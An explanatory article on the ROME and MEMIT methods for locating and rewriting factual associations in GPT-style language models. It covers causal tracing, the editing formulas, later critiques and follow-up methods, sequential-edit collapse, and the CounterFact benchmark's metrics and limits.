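# The ROME and MEMIT authors' case that facts in a language model can be located and rewritten

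## Where did the authors find that GPT recalls a fact?

After the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model ranks "Seattle" as the most likely next word. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the fact must be stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued that GPT recalls a fact about a subject in the middle layers of the network, in components called MLP modules, while it processes the last word piece of the subject's name. They then built ROME, a method that rewrites one fact by changing the weights of one such module.

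Kevin Meng and Alex Andonian worked at MIT, David Bau at Northeastern University and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Israel. Their main results come from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), and they repeated the tracing on GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). All three models are small and old by today's standards, so extending the findings to current models requires separate evidence.

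### Inside a transformer

GPT reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its only output is a probability for every possible next token. Meng and colleagues write each fact as a tuple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer), an example from their project page. A prompt expresses the subject and the relation, and the model has recalled the fact if its continuation names the object.

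Each token enters the network as a vector, its embedding, and then passes through a stack of layers (48 of them in GPT-2 XL). The vector that represents one token after one layer is a hidden state. One run of the model on one sentence thus yields a grid of hidden states, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. For token $i$ at layer $l$, the update is a plain sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

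The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from the attention module, which copies information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP module, which works on one token at a time and in two steps:

$$k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,u), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,k$$

The input $u$ is the token's previous hidden state plus the attention term, after a normalization step. $W_{fc}$ and $W_{proj}$ are the module's two weight matrices, $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity between them, and $k$ is the intermediate vector that the second matrix turns into the module's output. (GPT-J runs attention and MLP side by side instead of one after the other, which changes little for the argument.)

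Information moves between tokens only through attention, and only forwards. The last token of "Space Needle" is therefore the first position where the whole name is available, and its hidden states contain nothing about the later words "is in downtown". The model computes its prediction from the final hidden state of the last token in the prompt, so whatever it retrieves at the subject must reach "downtown" before it can affect the answer.

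### Causal tracing

Traces of "Seattle" appear in many places in the grid. Bau (2026) explained in a lecture that large networks hold information about the input nearly everywhere, and that the harder task is to find out which of it determines the output. To do that, researchers have to change an internal state and observe what happens to the answer. The authors call their version of this experiment causal tracing, and they adapted it from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

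The experiment runs the same model three times. In the clean run, GPT processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer, with a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in ordinary text. The model can no longer identify the subject and usually gets the answer wrong. The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but at one chosen token and layer the researchers replace the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run, then let the rest of the computation proceed without further changes. If the correct answer, "Seattle", becomes likely again, that single state carried enough information to restore the fact.

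Two quantities summarize the outcome. The total effect is the probability that the noise takes away from the correct object $o$:

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability that its restoration gives back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Repeating the third run for every cell of the grid produces a map of which states matter.

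### Results on GPT-2 XL

The authors averaged these maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, and the average total effect was 18.6%. Two regions of the grid stood out. One is in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from there. The discovery was the other region, which is much earlier, at the last subject token. Its strongest single state, at layer 15, had an average indirect effect of 8.7%.

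The 8.7-point gain is less than half of the 18.6 points that the noise removed. (An appendix gives the average probability after restoration at this peak as 15.0%, which would make the gain only about 6.5 points.) Part of the shortfall comes from averaging over facts that peak at different layers. When the authors picked the most effective layer separately for each fact, the average probability at the last subject token rose to 19.5%, recovering about three fifths of the loss. So the early site matters a good deal, but no single state there holds all the information needed to recall a fact.

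Meng and colleagues then asked which kind of module was responsible. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6%, against 1.6% for attention outputs. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect, peaking around layer 32. As they note in the appendix, restoring a single MLP or attention module's output did almost nothing, so they got these figures by restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time. The 6.6% is therefore the joint effect of about a fifth of the network's MLP modules, in a band centred on layer 17.

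A further test separates the MLP modules' contribution from that of the hidden states. The researchers again restored one clean hidden state at the last subject token, but this time they froze the MLP modules at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer recovered the answer, while restoring one in the higher layers still had most of its effect. The change happens in the middle layers. A natural reading is that a low-layer state identifies the subject and helps only because later MLP modules use it to retrieve information, which a higher-layer state already contains. Freezing the attention modules in the same way produced no comparable pattern. This test is better evidence for retrieval than the restoration figures alone, since it ties the effect to what the MLP modules compute.

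From these results, the authors hypothesized that GPT recalls facts in the MLP modules of a range of middle layers, while processing the last subject token. In this account, each module receives a vector that encodes the subject and adds remembered properties of that subject to the hidden state. The properties accumulate from layer to layer, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. The authors also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any given fact.

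The hypothesis describes an average, and the authors published exceptions. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", the first in the name. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it is mainly the title "Madame". In another case, no token in the person's name is decisive, and the model's prediction that the person played the piano seems to be based on the word "performing" in the prompt.

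The traces of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX looked similar to those of GPT-2 XL, except that attention in the first few layers at the last subject token mattered more. The authors said that attention weights might play a larger part in storing facts in those models, or that a network with fewer layers may have to gather up the subject's name more quickly.

### Does the pattern depend on the noise?

Causal tracing measures recovery from damage, so its results could depend on the kind of damage. To test this, the authors matched the noise to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, tried uniform instead of Gaussian noise, and corrupted the token after the subject along with the subject itself. The early site still appeared in each test, though the effects were smaller. With much weaker noise, the total effect was so small that there was little left to trace.

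All of these variants use noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, instead replaced the subject with another real one, so that the corrupted prompt for "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". Activation patching is the general name for this type of experiment. They traced GPT-2 XL on 145 such pairs. They reproduced a clear MLP peak around layer 16 at the last subject token when they used noise, but the peak no longer stood out when they swapped subjects. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

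Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noisy embeddings are unlike anything the model saw in training and may disrupt it in ways unrelated to the missing fact. Their direct evidence comes from a different task and a smaller model, GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module, copy the right name to the output. On clean sentences, these heads placed 0.58 of their attention on that name. Under noise, they gave the two names nearly equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention brought back the full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the noise results are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J,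 swapping produced a sharper peak than noise did.

Swapping the subject also removes less information than adding noise does. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so replacing one with the other preserves much of what the model needs to answer with a city, while noise removes all of it. Restoration therefore has less to repair after a swap. That might explain some of the gap in height, but not why the peak flattens.

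How much the last subject token stands out also depends partly on the measure. Meng and colleagues scored each restoration by the probability of the right answer. An alternative is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a wrong one. Using noise and probability, Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP effects at the last subject token summed to 1.74 times those at the middle tokens of the subject. With noise and logit difference, the ratio fell to 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect. With swapped subjects instead of noise, the same change of measure lowered the ratio from 4.33 to 1.22.

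If ten layers contributed independently, the effect of restoring them together would roughly equal the sum of their individual effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL, corrupting the input with noise and measuring probability as in the original experiments. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, while restoring single MLP layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15. The layers in a window may together perform a computation that none can perform alone, or restoring them may simply keep corrupted information out. In either case, a ten-layer result supports a claim about a region but gives little evidence about any particular layer inside it.

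The authors' checks show that their pattern does not depend on one particular noise distribution. The checks do not show how much of the pattern's sharpness comes from using noise at all, and on that point Zhang and Nanda have the stronger argument. Bau's own teaching has moved towards using pairs of real sentences. In the 2026 lecture, Bau describes noise as the original form of the experiment but demonstrates the experiment on GPT-J with "Miles Davis plays the" and "Yo-Yo Ma plays the", moving hidden states from the first run into the second to see where the prediction changes from "cello" to "trumpet".

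### Evidence from other methods and models

Experiments that use no noise avoid the dispute. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each. They removed components from an undamaged run instead of restoring them in a damaged one. Removing a component tests whether the model can do without it, while restoring one tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back.

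To see what information about a subject the hidden state at its last token contained, they translated that state into words, using the same step that turns the model's final state into a prediction. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". For many subjects, they measured the share of the 50 highest-ranked tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share, called the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. They then set the output of ten consecutive modules at the last subject token to zero. Zeroing the early MLP modules lowered the attributes rate by about 88%, while zeroing the attention modules lowered it by less than 30%. The translation into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

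The rest of Geva and colleagues' account fits and extends the authors' picture of later attention. Blocking the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the facts, the attention output at the last token in at least one layer had the model's eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In the subject's own hidden state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average. Attention therefore selects one property from the many that the MLP modules have supplied, rather than only carrying a finished answer forward. In 30.2% of the cases where attention did this in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer.

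*Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes from Bau's lab, treats the 88% figure as confirmation of the 2022 findings. The figure does confirm the role of the MLP modules at the subject. But Geva and colleagues, unlike the original account, find that facts are stored in the lower layers as well as the middle ones, and partly in attention.

The results also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing, with noise, on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The MLP pattern held for GPT and mostly for LLaMA. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers also had large effects at the last subject token. The number of layers, which Meng and colleagues had suggested as an explanation for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX,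 does not explain this effect, because several models with few layers did not show it.

Their results also cast doubt on the freezing test. Corrupting the attention layer that tracing had marked as most important reduced the restored effect by only 8% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and not at all in a DeepSeek model of the same size. But zeroing the output of five early attention layers in a row sharply reduced recall in both models. When one attention layer fails, the information it would have carried can arrive by other routes, so the test tends to understate the role of attention. This changes little for GPT-2 XL, because zeroing modules in that model again pointed to the early MLP layers.

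The comparison using models least like GPT is *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, October 2026), which traced facts in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. These models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and read it in both directions. Because their training uses a mask symbol in place of missing words, the researchers could corrupt the subject by masking it, which avoids the objection to unfamiliar noise. They rescaled the indirect effect so that 1 means full recovery of the answer.

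In LLaDA-8B the effect again occurred almost entirely at the subject's tokens, and mostly in MLP modules. Restoring windows of ten layers, the width Meng and colleagues had used, produced peaks at layers 0–8 and 18–25. The second peak was an artefact of the window. Restoring only the MLP modules recovered 0.917 in the early band and 0.207 in the late one, and the late layers only passed on what the early ones had retrieved. No single MLP layer in either band recovered more than about 0.03. The retrieval came from a group of layers working together. MLP layers 1–8 recovered 0.781 on their own, and 0.943 with the attention module of layer 0.

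That attention module has no counterpart in the 2022 hypothesis. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend only to the words of the relation, layer 0 kept 84% of its effect. So in a diffusion model, the MLP modules look up a fact by a blend of subject and relation, and rewording the fact changes the lookup somewhat. A GPT model cannot form this blend in a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown", because the subject's tokens cannot attend to the words to their right. Its MLP modules have to look up the fact by subject alone, and ROME relies on this when it stores a new fact under a vector that represents only the subject's name.

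## How do ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact?

ROME and MEMIT both change $W_{proj}$, the second weight matrix of an MLP module, written here as $W$. In GPT-2 XL, $W$ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. Both methods treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each published in 1972.

Such a memory stores pairs of vectors, called keys and values. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the corresponding columns of $V$ are their values, then $W$ should satisfy $WK \approx V$, so that multiplying $W$ by a key returns its value. If each key has 6,400 numbers, $W$ can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 6,400 linearly independent keys. With more keys, it generally can't return every value exactly, so the usual choice of $W$ minimizes the total squared error.

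In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as key-value memories in which each neuron acts as a key with its own value. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole pattern of activity across the neurons as one key. In their view, a fact has no neuron of its own, and an edit changes many weights slightly. They took the rule for adding a new key-value pair from Bau's 2020 work on editing image generators. Bau and colleagues had to search for the new weights by optimization because those networks had convolutional layers, but for an MLP's matrix, Meng and colleagues could calculate them directly with a formula.

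### ROME in three steps

Suppose the aim is to make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris.

ROME first computes a key $k_*$ for the subject. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and reads the intermediate vector at the last subject token in layer 18. It then averages these vectors, because the words before a name affect them. Without the random texts, the overall CounterFact score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

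The second step finds a value $v_*$, a vector that makes "Paris" the likely continuation of the prompt when it replaces the MLP module's output at the last subject token. ROME searches for this vector by gradient descent, with all weights fixed. The original output also carries other information about the Space Needle, which the search could destroy, so ROME penalizes changes in the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a". The penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that credited the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL sometimes described the game as office software.

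The third step writes the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the value the memory should return and the one it returns now. The matrix $C = KK^T$ records how heavily the old keys use each direction of the key space. Those keys are unknown, so the researchers estimated $C$, up to a constant factor, using 100,000 intermediate vectors collected from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shifts the change away from heavily used directions.

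The formula gives the matrix $\hat{W}$ that minimizes $\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and the constraint then fixes $\Lambda$. This derivation assumes that the trained $W$ is already at the least-squares optimum, which is hard to check. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same formula from a weaker requirement, that the new matrix should change the outputs for old keys as little as possible.

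A two-dimensional example shows what $C$ does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that the memory returns every key unchanged. Let $C = \text{diag}(2, 1)$, as if the memory held the old key $(1, 0)$ twice and $(0, 1)$ once. The new key is $k_* = (1, 1)$ and its value should be $v_* = (3, 1)$. The gap is then $(2, 0)$, $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(\tfrac12, 1)$, and the denominator is $\tfrac32$, which makes $\Lambda = (\tfrac43, 0)$. The update is

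$$\Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 4/3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$, as required. The output for $(1, 0)$, the more heavily used key, moves by $\tfrac23$, while the output for $(0, 1)$ moves by $\tfrac43$. With the first key counted twice, the squared damage totals $\tfrac83$. An update that ignored $C$ would move both outputs by 1, for a total of 3. Taking $C$ into account reduces the damage but can't remove it, because the new key overlaps with both old ones.

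### MEMIT: many facts at once

One ROME edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL, and a user can make edits one after another. But when Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, ROME worked well for up to 10 facts and degraded starting at 32. The formula partly explains this. $C$ describes Wikipedia text and doesn't change between edits, so it doesn't specifically protect the facts that earlier edits wrote. All the changes also accumulate in a single layer.

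MEMIT writes a whole batch together. Let $K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix that minimizes the squared error over both sets:

$$\|\hat{W}K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - M_1\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(\hat{W}K_0 - M_0)K_0^T + (\hat{W}K_1 - M_1)K_1^T = 0$$

Now write $\hat{W}$ as $W_0 + \Delta$. The old weights are already optimal for the old pairs, so the term $(W_0K_0 - M_0)K_0^T$ is zero and drops out. With $C_0$ for $K_0K_0^T$ and $R = M_1 - W_0K_1$ for the gaps of all the new facts, the rest rearranges to

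$$\Delta = RK_1^T(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The size of $C_0$ matters in MEMIT, whereas doubling $C$ in ROME changes nothing because $C$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In MEMIT, $C_0$ is an average over Wikipedia text multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which acts like the number of old keys the memory is supposed to hold. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 15,000 for GPT-J. A larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the original model and weakens the edits.

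In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0 = \text{diag}(2, 1)$, MEMIT's formula maps the new key to $(2.2, 1)$ instead of $(3, 1)$, and the outputs for the old keys move by 0.4 and 0.8. Every change is 60% of ROME's, so the edit falls short of its target but does less damage. It falls short because MEMIT balances the new fact against the old ones, whereas ROME requires the matrix to fit the new fact exactly.

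MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. For GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing had found the largest role for MLP modules. Gradient descent first finds a hidden state $z$ for layer 8, at the last subject token, that makes the model predict the new object. The edit then has to close the gap between $z$ and the current hidden state $h^{(8)}$, and layer $l$ receives the share

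$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h^{(8)}}{8 - l + 1}$$

The researchers therefore try to close one sixth of the gap by editing layer 3. This edit alters everything above it, so they run the model again before editing layer 4 to close one fifth of what remains. The fractions continue through a quarter, a third and a half until layer 8, where the edit is meant to close the whole remainder. If every update hit its target, each would close one sixth of the original gap. Because the least-squares update tends to undershoot, the edits to later layers also have to make up part of the shortfall.

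### Does the exact constraint matter?

In small batches, ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts better than MEMIT's, which Meng and colleagues attributed to ROME's exact constraint. But the methods also differ in how many layers they change. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* isolates the effect of the constraint by restricting both methods to one layer and one fact at a time. Their overall scores then differed by at most a tenth of a point on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, ROME led by less than one point.

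In the same study, MEMIT handled batches of up to 256 facts on Llama 2, 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and 4,096 on GPT-J when it changed only one layer. For larger batches, spreading the change over several layers helped the two GPT models but not Llama 2. Much of MEMIT's advantage over repeated ROME therefore comes from solving for many facts together.

Gupta and colleagues also built EMMET, a version of ROME that imposes exact constraints on a whole batch, and found that it performs much like MEMIT for up to 10,000 facts. When some of the new keys nearly coincide, meeting every constraint exactly makes the calculation unstable, so EMMET adds 0.1 to the diagonal of one of the matrices it inverts. The constraints then no longer hold exactly, and the formula becomes algebraically identical to MEMIT's with $C_0$ multiplied by 0.1, which helps explain why the two methods perform similarly.

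### Damage from repeated edits

Editing facts in one batch keeps them from interfering with one another, but corrections usually arrive over time. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact after another. With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, but the model's performance on earlier edits, facts about similar subjects and ordinary language tasks slowly declined. Somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, the model abruptly lost nearly all earlier edits, failed at the language tasks and could no longer be edited to add new facts.

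A single edit triggered each collapse. When the researchers applied one of these "disabling edits" to an untouched model, it ruined that model too, moving the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit does. They concluded that disabling edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME.

Two of the three researchers soon corrected that conclusion. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the disabling edits to the released code, which mixed two kinds of key. In some places it used the average over random contexts, $k_*$, and in others the key from the bare prompt, $k_o$:

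$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = (v_* - Wk_o)\,\frac{k_*^TC^{-1}}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_o}$$

The mistake is harmless when the two keys are similar, but the update becomes very large if they differ so much that the denominator comes close to zero. After 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 62.4% with the original code and 97.9% with a corrected version that used $k_*$ throughout. The corrected version still damaged the model gradually. Its specificity was 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model and 59.5% when the edits accumulated.

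For some subjects, the context changes the key so much that no single vector represents the name, so the idea of one key per subject doesn't always hold. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), which followed *Rebuilding ROME*, tested the averaged-key fix on the facts that had caused collapses. The models no longer collapsed, but most of the edits failed because the bare prompt produced a key too different from the average. Putting random text before the test prompt raised efficacy to 100% on GPT-2 XL, but only 17% of the edits still worked when the prompt was reworded.

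The coding error doesn't explain MEMIT's behaviour. When the 2024 study of forgetting applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, the model declined more slowly than with ROME and collapsed after about 1,400 edits. The last edit before the collapse didn't make an unedited GPT-J collapse, so the damage had built up over the earlier edits.

### AlphaEdit and its successors

AlphaEdit, published by Junfeng Fang and colleagues in 2025, was an influential attempt to stop this accumulation. It restricts each update to the null space of the old keys, which is the set of directions orthogonal to all of them. An update of any size in those directions leaves the output for every old key unchanged. The method also penalizes the size of the update and any change to the outputs for previously edited facts.

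The guarantee requires unused directions, but *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that real models generally have none. AlphaEdit therefore treats barely used directions as empty. In the two-dimensional example, the old keys use both directions, so a strict null space would permit no edit. If the less used direction counts as empty, the output for $(1, 0)$ stays fixed, but the output for $(0, 1)$ has to move by 2, compared with $\tfrac43$ under ROME. In a real model, each edit disturbs the old outputs only slightly. Liu and colleagues found that over the course of 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, these disturbances added up and often exceeded those from MEMIT.

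Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, question whether the projection does much. On Llama 3 it removed only a few dozen directions, and switching it off barely changed the results. Whether editing succeeded or failed depended instead on the strength of the penalty on the update's size. Without the projection, AlphaEdit's formula is MEMIT's with a uniform penalty in place of $C_0$ and with the keys of earlier edits added. Removing more directions improved specificity, but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains the drop by noting that the new key may lie largely in the directions that the projection removes.

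FisherEdit replaces the uniform penalty with one that weights each parameter by how strongly it affects the model's predictions. Its average scores on CounterFact were only one to two and a half points above AlphaEdit's. BetaEdit puts the term for old knowledge back into the formula and recomputes the null space every 1,000 edits so that it also covers earlier edits. Liu and colleagues compared BetaEdit with AlphaEdit and with a version of MEMIT that also protects the keys of earlier edits. They made CounterFact edits one at a time, and the table gives the percentage for which the new object was the model's top prediction afterward.

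| Model | Number of edits | MEMIT, protecting earlier edits | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |

Results on GPT-J, a model released in 2021, overstate how durable AlphaEdit is on newer models. At 5,000 edits, the modified MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit on both newer models, which supports Yang and colleagues' doubts about the projection. BetaEdit's lead at 10,000 edits depends on combining its two changes, because Llama 3 and Qwen3 collapsed when either was removed.

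In an independent replication, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) found similar limits, though some of their results are hard to interpret. They reproduced the original efficacy, generalization and specificity at 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 50% on all four models they tested. They counted an edit as successful if the new object was more probable than the old one, so a broken model that ranks the two at random would also score about 50%. By 10,000 edits GPT-J was back at 97.8%, and they could not tell whether the recovery was real. Liu and colleagues reported 95.9% for GPT-J at 5,000 edits on a stricter measure, which suggests that the dip may be an artefact of the evaluation. The evidence of damage to Llama 3 is stronger, since its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by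 10,000 edits.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, after only 2,000 edits. For Gemma 2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect that a normalization step after the MLP module is the cause. ROME and its descendants calculate their edits as if the module's output reached the hidden state unchanged, but this step rescales it.

All these remedies work best when each edit concerns a different subject, as in CounterFact. The key identifies the subject but not the relation, so two new facts about the Space Needle would have almost the same key but need different values. Liu and colleagues list repeated edits to one subject among the cases BetaEdit handles poorly. They also tried taking the key from the last token of the prompt, where the relation is available. But many prompts end in words such as "is", so the keys overlapped even more, and all three models collapsed within 2,000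 edits.

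## Does an edited model know the new fact or only repeat it?

Suppose an edit makes GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". It may have learned only to produce that word after that prompt. On their project page, Meng and colleagues call this saying a fact rather than knowing it. In their view, knowledge generalizes to other wordings and contexts, so the model should also treat a visit to the tower as a trip to Rome. Knowledge is also specific, so the model shouldn't place other Paris landmarks in Rome.

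### From zsRE to CounterFact

Earlier work on model editing relied on zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Meng and colleagues ran ROME on 10,000 of its records, each with a fact, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact, and GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited prompts. They still considered zsRE a weak test because an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects, and zsRE draws its unrelated facts from a very wide range. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered specificity only from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE, but cut it almost in half on CounterFact. Peter Hase and colleagues had also observed in 2021 that standard benchmarks often use new answers to which the model already assigns a high probability, which makes editing look easier than it is.

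CounterFact therefore uses false facts that initially score lower than the true ones. A record for the Eiffel Tower would contain the edit prompt, two paraphrases of it, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as the Louvre, for which "Paris" should remain the answer. It would also contain three openings that mention the tower, for the model to continue freely.

Write $o^*$ for the new object (Rome) and $o^c$ for the true one (Paris). Three scores give the percentage of prompts on which an inequality holds after the edit:

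- Efficacy: $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ on the edit prompt.
- Generalization: $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ on the paraphrases.
- Specificity: $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$ on the prompts about neighbouring subjects.

The overall score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/E + 1/G + 1/N}$$

$E$, $G$ and $N$ stand for efficacy, generalization and specificity. Free text gets separate scores for fluency, which drops when the model repeats itself, and for consistency, which measures how closely the wording resembles texts about things that really have the new property.

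The table gives the main results. For GPT-2 XL, the researchers made each of 7,500 edits to a fresh copy of the model. For GPT-J, they made 10,000 edits to one copy before testing it.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
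| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-J, repeated ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2 XL taught the model the new fact, but the model also applied it to neighbouring subjects. With constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move, the model did this much less but failed on about half of the paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems. MEMIT did nearly as well with 10,000 facts at once, and on the larger GPT-NeoX it scored 97.2 on the edited facts, 82.2 on paraphrases and 70.8 on neighbouring subjects.

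### What the scores leave out

All three scores compare only two probabilities. An edit counts as a success if "Rome" has a probability of 2% and "Paris" 1%, even if the model would continue with something else. The unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the false object the higher probability in 22.2% of the records, so the edit did not have to reverse the order in those cases.

A broken model can also score well. After 10,000 ROME edits, GPT-J chose between the two objects at about chance level, yet its overall score was more than twice that of the unedited model. The fine-tuned model scored 67.6 on the same task, although Meng and colleagues reported that it could no longer generate usable text.

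These faults in the benchmark don't show that ROME's edits are shallow. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompt and 62.7 points on paraphrases. On zsRE, where an edit counts only if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction, MEMIT succeeded on 96.7% of 10,000 edited prompts and 89.7% of their paraphrases.

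The authors' most direct evidence that knowing a fact differs from saying it comes from editing another part of the network, the attention module near the end of the prompt, where causal tracing had found its late site. According to the project page, this edit had fair efficacy and specificity but failed completely to generalize. Paraphrases can therefore expose a model that merely repeats a sentence, but passing them falls far short of showing that the model applies the fact wherever it matters.

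Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, using 50 new facts. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to judge it more fluent. The two methods had almost identical automatic fluency scores, so the volunteers noticed a loss of fluency that those scores did not show. Constrained fine-tuning generalized poorly, which makes ROME's advantage in consistency less impressive.

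### What should follow from the new fact

ROME edits work in only one direction. The authors acknowledged that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. MEMIT has the same limit. The edit relies on a key that the model produces only when the prompt contains the subject's name. After the Eiffel Tower edit, GPT-2 can still place the tower in Paris if the prompt starts from Paris. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model answers "English" when the prompt names her but "French" when it identifies her by one of her films.

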